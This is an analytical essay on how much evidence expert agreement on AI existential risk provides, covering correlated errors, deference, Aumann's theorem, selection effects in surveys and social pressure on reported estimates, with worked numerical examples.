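Under Bayes' rule, agreement is evidence of danger only if it is more likely when the danger is real than when it isn't. Suppose a reader puts the risk at 10% and then learns that a group agrees on a high estimate. If such agreement is 60% likely when a catastrophe is coming and 10% likely otherwise, the reader's estimate should rise to 40%. If the group attracts mostly worried people, those figures might be 95% and 80%, and the estimate should rise only to about 12%.

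### Do these people reason well?

Nobody has a track record of forecasting existential catastrophes, and people who are more worried about them haven't been more accurate on other questions. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on early questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

Supporters of the argument can reply that the relevant skill is knowing the subject, since people who haven't encountered a field's main arguments are poor judges of them. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation.

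People who know a field's ideas well aren't necessarily right, though, as astrology shows. And 78% of the same experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many of them were concerned without knowing the vocabulary.

### Why many opinions can count as few

Averaging people's estimates works because their errors partly cancel. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) gives the classic conditions for this, which go back to Francis Galton in 1907. The estimates must be largely unbiased and independent. When people can see one another's predictions, their judgments become more correlated and the crowd can do worse.

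For AI risk, a person's error is the distance between their estimate and the one that the available evidence best supports. Let r be the correlation between two people's errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same error. If n people's errors all have the same variance σ², and every pair has correlation r, the variance of the group's average error is:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

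For m people with unrelated errors it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people who would be as informative as the group:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Clemen and Winkler analysed this problem in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) and found that the upper limits "tend to be remarkably low". For the 59 summit attendees and an r of 0.3, the formula gives 59 divided by 18.4, or about 3.

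| Correlation between errors | 10 people count as | 59 people count as | 1,000 people count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 59 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 15.1 | 19.6 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The result can't exceed 1/r, however many people take part. Once r reaches 0.3, a survey of 1,000 people is barely better than one of 59.

Nobody has measured r, the correlation between respondents' errors, for estimates of AI risk, and a single poll can't reveal it. If every attendee had read the same misleading book and raised their estimate by 15 points, the answers would be just as far apart as before. The summit's mean of 34% would have a standard error of about 3 points if the errors were independent, but about 16 points if r were 0.3.

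Research on other experts suggests that r is well above zero. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009), cite an average correlation of 0.60 between 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine who forecast how many pages it would sell. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and above 0.8 in economics and sports. These figures overstate the correlation between experts' errors because they measure the correlation between judgments, and two good doctors agree partly because both are right. But the causes of correlation listed in the literature also apply to AI safety, where experts have the same basic information and similar training, and discuss their views openly.

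A wide spread of answers doesn't prove independence either. In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert weighs the same pieces of information, with some random error. More error makes their answers differ more but gives them no new information.

One outsider can therefore improve a combined estimate more than many insiders. If r is 0.3, a sixtieth attendee would raise the effective number of opinions by about 0.002. An equally competent outsider whose errors are unrelated to the attendees' would raise it by 1, if given about a quarter of the weight in the combined estimate.

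The best reply to this objection is that the sources these people share may be correct. If the arguments for danger are sound, everyone who understands them should reach similar views, just as everyone who checks a correct proof accepts it. The formula shows that the number of people who agree adds little evidence, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

### Own views and borrowed ones

Rationalists and effective altruists distinguish between two kinds of belief. According to the EA Forum's *Independent impression*, an independent impression is a belief someone forms without deferring to others, while an all-things-considered belief allows for deference. An independent impression can draw on other people's reasons, but not on the mere fact that they hold a view.

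Suppose ten people form their own estimates. Ingrid says 60%, and the other nine say 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 30% and 50%. The mean is 24%. The nine respect Ingrid, so each moves halfway towards her estimate. The estimates now run from 32.5% to 60%, with a mean of 42%, and Ingrid's opinion has 55% of the weight in that mean. If the errors in the original ten estimates were independent, the new mean is only as precise as the mean of three independent estimates.

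If Ingrid really does know much more, each of the nine may have been right to move toward her estimate. But it would then be a mistake to count the ten answers as ten independent opinions.

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Sam Clarke guessed that people treat one another's forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive as independent when all the knowledge comes from the same ten or so people. This could make them overconfident, and people who talk to each other most could converge without good reason. He thought discussions of p(doom) might have the same problem.

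In October 2022, 91 forum users responded to a post inviting readers to take a survey, and named the people they deferred to most on AI timelines. *Deference on AI timelines* reports that they most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her forecasts of advanced AI, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky. The organisers put Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky in one cluster because their views rest on similar assumptions or arguments.

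This only partly fits Clarke's suspicion. More respondents than he expected said they relied on their own view, and the rest named a wider variety of people. One reader suspected that respondents overstated their independence because having one's own view is prestigious. The respondents were volunteers, and the survey covered dates, not risk.

People may not know when they are deferring. One reader of Clarke's post argued that someone who hears "AI is N years away" along with technical reasons may feel persuaded by the reasons when they are in fact trusting the speaker. The reasons are usually filtered too, because the speaker may not know, or may not mention, the opposing arguments. Another reader described "anti-deference", in which people inside the community reject a view because a well-known sceptic holds it. That would also make their errors more alike.

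A reader of Bensinger's 2021 poll was surprised by how much the answers varied and suggested that future surveys ask respondents for both an estimate based only on their own reasoning and an all-things-considered estimate that also takes other people's views into account. The reader predicted that the all-things-considered estimates would vary less. If so, the difference in spread would show how much of any agreement comes from deference.

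Asking for both wouldn't fully solve the problem. One forecaster says in a footnote under *Broad Timelines* that they usually state probabilities close to their non-deferring view, to avoid cascades of deference. But they find it hard to separate that view from their deferring one, because their own view comes from talking to many people.

### Aumann's theorem and lasting disagreement

Ideally rational people would no longer disagree once they learned one another's opinions. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same priors, revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of their posteriors for an event, then those posteriors are equal. A prior is a person's probability before seeing the evidence, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and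 so on without end.

Suppose Ana and Ben both start at 20% and then study independent sets of evidence. Ana's evidence multiplies her odds by 4, which raises her estimate to 50%. Ben's divides his odds by 4, which lowers his to about 6%. They tell each other only their new estimates. Since each knows where the other started, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was and combine it with their own. Both then return to 20%.

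Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, explain that similar results hold under weaker conditions. People needn't be perfect Bayesians or be certain of each other's opinions and honesty. If they are merely confident of these, they can disagree only slightly. The most important assumption is that people with the same information would believe the same thing.

Most real disagreements look odd by this standard. If John estimates that a car is six years old and Mary then says three, Mary shouldn't be able to predict that John's next estimate will be above three, because he should already have taken hers into account, but in practice she usually can. Cowen and Hanson think people favour their own reasoning but disapprove of others who do the same. They therefore call typical disagreements dishonest, though they believe self-deception hides this from the people involved.

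Rationalists know Aumann's agreement theorem well, and they still disagree. Yudkowsky and Hanson both held that if a factual disagreement is common knowledge, somebody is being irrational. Yet *Karate Kid and Realistic Expectations for Disagreement Resolution* notes that their debate about whether AI would advance in a sudden leap was never really resolved.

Nate Soares of MIRI made a longer attempt, which he describes in *Hashing out long standing disagreements seems low value*. By his rough estimate, he spent 100 hours trying to reach agreement with Christiano, 40 with Daniel Dewey, 30 with Nick Beckstead and 20 with Karnofsky. He tried live debate, facilitated discussion and slow written exchanges, and none of them noticeably sped up agreement. His views and Christiano's didn't converge much, and he assumed that Christiano could reasonably see him as the stubborn one.

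Such disagreements are puzzling only if the people involved meet the theorem's conditions. A reader of *Don't Double Crux With Suicide Rock* argued that on many topics nobody is honest or rational enough for it to apply. Even honest and rational people can disagree just because their priors differ, as they did between the two sides in the adversarial collaboration.

The theorem doesn't support the argument from agreement either. If a group reached the same number by exchanging opinions, that number would reflect everyone's evidence, but it would be a single pooled opinion. Counting it once per member would count the same evidence many times.

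### Who joins and who replies

People who see little danger in AI have little reason to work on AI safety. This can have a large effect on survey results, as in a model of 1,000 imaginary people who have all considered the question equally carefully. Those with higher estimates are more likely to join the field and, once there, more likely to answer a survey.

| Estimate | People | Share who join | Members | Share of members who reply | Replies |
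|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 5% | 15 | 40% | 6 |
| 5% | 150 | 10% | 15 | 40% | 6 |
| 10% | 100 | 20% | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| 15% | 100 | 20% | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| 25% | 200 | 30% | 60 | 60% | 36 |
| 50% | 100 | 40% | 40 | 60% | 24 |
| 80% | 50 | 40% | 20 | 60% | 12 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | | **190** | | **104** |

Nobody in the model changes their mind, but the survey gives a very different picture from the whole population:

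| | Everyone | Members | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 18% | 30% | 32% |
| Median | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| Middle half of answers | 1% to 25% | 10% to 50% | 15% to 50% |
| Interquartile range | 24 points | 40 points | 35 points |
| Odds ratio between the quartiles | 33 | 9 | 6 |

The median rises from 10% to 25%, and the spread in odds shrinks to less than a fifth of its original size. The spread in percentage points grows when people join, because the closely bunched low answers drop out. It then shrinks when some members don't reply.

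The first column has the same quartiles as the answers of published AI researchers in December 2024, and the last column's quartiles nearly match those from the 2026 summit. The example shows that selection could have caused all of the real difference, even if safety researchers knew nothing that other AI researchers don't. It isn't evidence that selection did cause it, because the joining and reply rates were invented to produce this match.

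When AI Impacts announced the results of its 2023 survey, which had a response rate of 15%, readers argued about how strong the selection effect was. One critic pointed out that several leading medical journals expect surveys to have a response rate of at least 60%. About 40% of respondents had put at least a 10% chance on extinction or a similar outcome, and another reader calculated that the true share would be only about 20% if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as others.

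That reader thought a factor of three was implausible. The invitation had described the survey as about progress in AI, and response rates differed by at most about 1.5-fold between demographic groups. A factor of 1.5, which is also the largest difference in reply rates in the model above, would bring the 40% down to about 31%. Most of the selection in the model happens when people join, because people with an estimate of 50% are eight times as likely to join as people with an estimate of 1%. A person's estimate probably does affect their choice of career much more than their decision to fill in a form.

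A reader of *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compared polls of safety researchers to polls of philosophers of religion. Most philosophers of religion believe in God, but citing them as evidence that most philosophers do would be misleading.

Selection can lower estimates too. A skilled forecaster who comes to believe AI is dangerous may leave general forecasting to work on AI safety. The remaining forecasters would then be less worried, on average, than the original group.

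### Did good reasons convince them?

The most important reply to the selection objection is that people may join the group because they studied the arguments and found them sound. If so, the group's high estimates result from knowledge, and correcting for selection would discard that knowledge. Field found that the least concerned experts knew the fewest safety concepts, as this account predicts, but the same pattern would appear if worried people read more about what worries them.

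Readers of Soares's essay had a similar argument about LessWrong. One feared that the site had collected arguments for danger much more thoroughly than arguments against it. Suppose there are 50 pieces of evidence for doom and 500 against, and the community has found 25 of the first and 5 of the second. Its members would see a ratio of 5 to 1 in favour of doom when the true ratio is 1 to 10.

Another reader replied that arguments for a round Earth are easier to find than arguments for a flat one, and that nobody takes this as a sign of bias. The first reader answered that a round Earth has massive observational support, while the case for an AI catastrophe depends much more on theory. That difference matters because observations can correct a community that has collected arguments mostly for one side.

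Surveys could test whether people are persuaded of the risk after entering the field or enter because they are already worried, by recording their estimates before they enter and again after several years. If newcomers' estimates are already as high as veterans', their concern came before their expertise. The existing evidence is thin, but most respondents to the 2020 poll had lowered their estimate of the risk from a single hostile AI system since their first year in the field, so experience doesn't increase concern about every danger.

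### The summit's invitations

Organisers can add further selection. After the Centre for Effective Altruism published its 2026 summit poll, a forum user called Jan objected that the attendees were "heavily selected for belief alignment". He associated them with effective altruism and two research hubs, Constellation and Trajan House, and guessed that this group represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

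Jan described an echo chamber in which organisers invite people partly because they share a set of ideas, have them read memos by central figures who hold those ideas, poll them, and then report that leaders in the field agree. His example was preventing humans from using AI to seize power, which attendees gave high priority and several widely read memos had promoted.

The organiser accepted that the group was selected for its concern with existential risk, the subject of the event. But the organisers soon began ranking the memos by attendees' votes, and many people had probably answered the survey before reading the memos. The organiser thought the results showed a wide range of opinion among leaders.

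A second critic thought this missed Jan's point, because several other groups also care about existential risk:

- people around MIRI
- the Pause AI movement
- academic machine-learning researchers
- people who study safety as a social and political problem, or as one involving many AI systems
- people around Anthropic, who are more favourable to racing ahead

One attendee replied that about two and a half of these five were decently represented. The second critic proposed the stricter test of whether the organisers had invited the few people in each group who most strongly criticise the consensus. He guessed the summit would get a medium score. He also worried that, with so many attendees, the averages mixed a few real thought leaders with much less influential people.

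The missing groups would move the median in different directions. MIRI staff gave far higher estimates than others in 2021, and academic researchers usually give lower ones than safety researchers. Leaving out some of both would have little effect on the median but would make estimates look less varied than they are across the field. The criticism of the memos mainly affects the questions about priorities, since Jan didn't claim that the memos had changed anyone's estimate of the risk.

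### Pressure on the answers

Even people who join and reply for unrelated reasons may not report what they believe. Bensinger argued that people with high estimates may keep quiet because they fear sounding like prophets of doom, starting a panic, encouraging a race to build AI or prompting badly designed laws. People are also more likely to be asked to justify a number far from the usual view. And if the first people to publish estimates are optimists, other optimists may feel freer to follow. He compared this to early 2020, when many scientists understated the danger of COVID.

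One commenter said he had done something similar. In two conversations with people he thought would dislike high numbers, he gave lower probabilities than usual for the arrival of transformative AI, and only realised it afterwards.

Anonymity should remove this pressure, but earlier anonymous polls gave lower figures than Bensinger's. The same commenter suggested that this is because people with less expertise defer to what they take to be the expert consensus, which they know from public statements. Someone whose own estimate is 40%, but who has seen public estimates of around 10%, might move halfway and write 25% even on an anonymous form.

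Other pressures may push estimates up. Some of Bensinger's respondents may have moved towards his known pessimism, and researchers may overestimate how worried their colleagues are and defer to that. Critics add that the jobs and status of AI safety researchers depend on the risk being high. One forum user disagreed, saying that becoming an AI safety researcher is a very poor way to get rich or famous. That is a good reason to doubt that people entered the field for gain, but a weaker reason to doubt that people in the field have trouble concluding that their work is unnecessary.

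An experiment could measure some of these effects. Organisers could split a mailing list at random and send both halves the same questions, one half in the name of a known pessimist and the other in the name of a neutral university, then compare the medians. They could also randomise whether names appear next to answers.

### Does disagreement make the estimates worthless?

The argument from agreement can also be reversed, so that lasting disagreement becomes a reason to ignore the whole field. One reader of Soares's essay used this to explain why many machine-learning engineers don't engage with arguments for a high p(doom). In this reader's account, the engineers see from a distance a field that has disagreed about basic questions for years, whose theories have produced few distinctive predictions, and which would carry on however well someone criticised any one part of it.

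Others replied that scientists in every field are slow to change their minds, and that a good enough critique could still persuade people in this one. One of them wrote that if someone showed that advanced AI would have human-friendly values by default, MIRI would "throw a party and close up shop". Another doubted that this alone would be enough. The first reader accepted that disagreement is normal in a young field but thought alignment researchers hadn't yet settled what counts as good work. He expected them to eventually discard more than 80% of their output. A third participant added that work on preventing existential risk can't be fully experimental, because nobody can run the decisive test and learn from failure.

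Disagreement limits how reliable any single estimate can be. Whatever the best-supported probability is, the summit attendees' root-mean-square error must be at least 24 percentage points, the standard deviation of their answers. But this measure gives extra weight to large errors. If the best-supported probability were 15%, at least half of the attendees would be within 10 points of it.

At least a quarter of the attendees put the risk at 50% or more. A reader who gives them only a 10% chance of being right, and assumes there is no risk at all if they are wrong, should still estimate the risk at 5% or more. To keep that estimate below 1%, the reader would have to be more than 98% sure that they are wrong.

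This reasoning proves too much if one applies it to every group with alarming beliefs, since a doomsday cult whose members are all certain would pass the same test. The number of people who share the belief doesn't settle whether AI safety researchers deserve a weight of 10% or 0.1%, because that depends on how well they reason, how independent they are and how they came to be in the group.

Selection for worry weakens the claim that the risk is high much more than the claim that it isn't negligible. Among the 1,000 people in the invented model, before anyone joined or replied, the median estimate was 10%, and 70% gave 5% or more. Results from real groups with less of this selection are mixed. The median among published AI researchers was also 10%, but the tournament's superforecasters gave a median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100.

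Among eight billion people, a 0.38% risk still amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, which few people would call negligible. The lowest estimate among the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration was one in a million, or at most 8,000 expected deaths. Someone who accepts that estimate rejects even the weaker claim, and could point out that the worried groups would probably look much the same if the estimate were correct.
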